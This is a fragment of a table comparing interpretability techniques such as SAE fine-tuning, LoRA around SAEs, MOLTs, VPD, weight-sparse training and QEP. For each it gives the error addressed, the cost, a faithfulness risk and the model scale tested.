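| Short output-matching fine-tune | 20–50% of one SAE's loss increase | 25 million extra tokens | Effect on traces | Gemma-2-2B |
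| LoRA around SAEs | 30–55% of one SAE's loss increase | A changed model | Repairs that look like real computation | Gemma-2-27B with one SAE, Llama-3.1-8B with several |
| MOLTs | Reconstruction and reactions to small changes | Larger active units and more complex graphs | Performance across a whole model | One layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| VPD | Stability when only some layers are replaced | Repeated runs with weakened weights during training | Failure under long adversarial search | 67 million parameters |
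| Weight-sparse training | No dictionary error | A new model | Unfaithful pruning | Small models trained for the purpose |
| QEP | Inherited error in quantized models | A correction fitted at each layer | Compensation would mislead a trace | Llama-2-70B |
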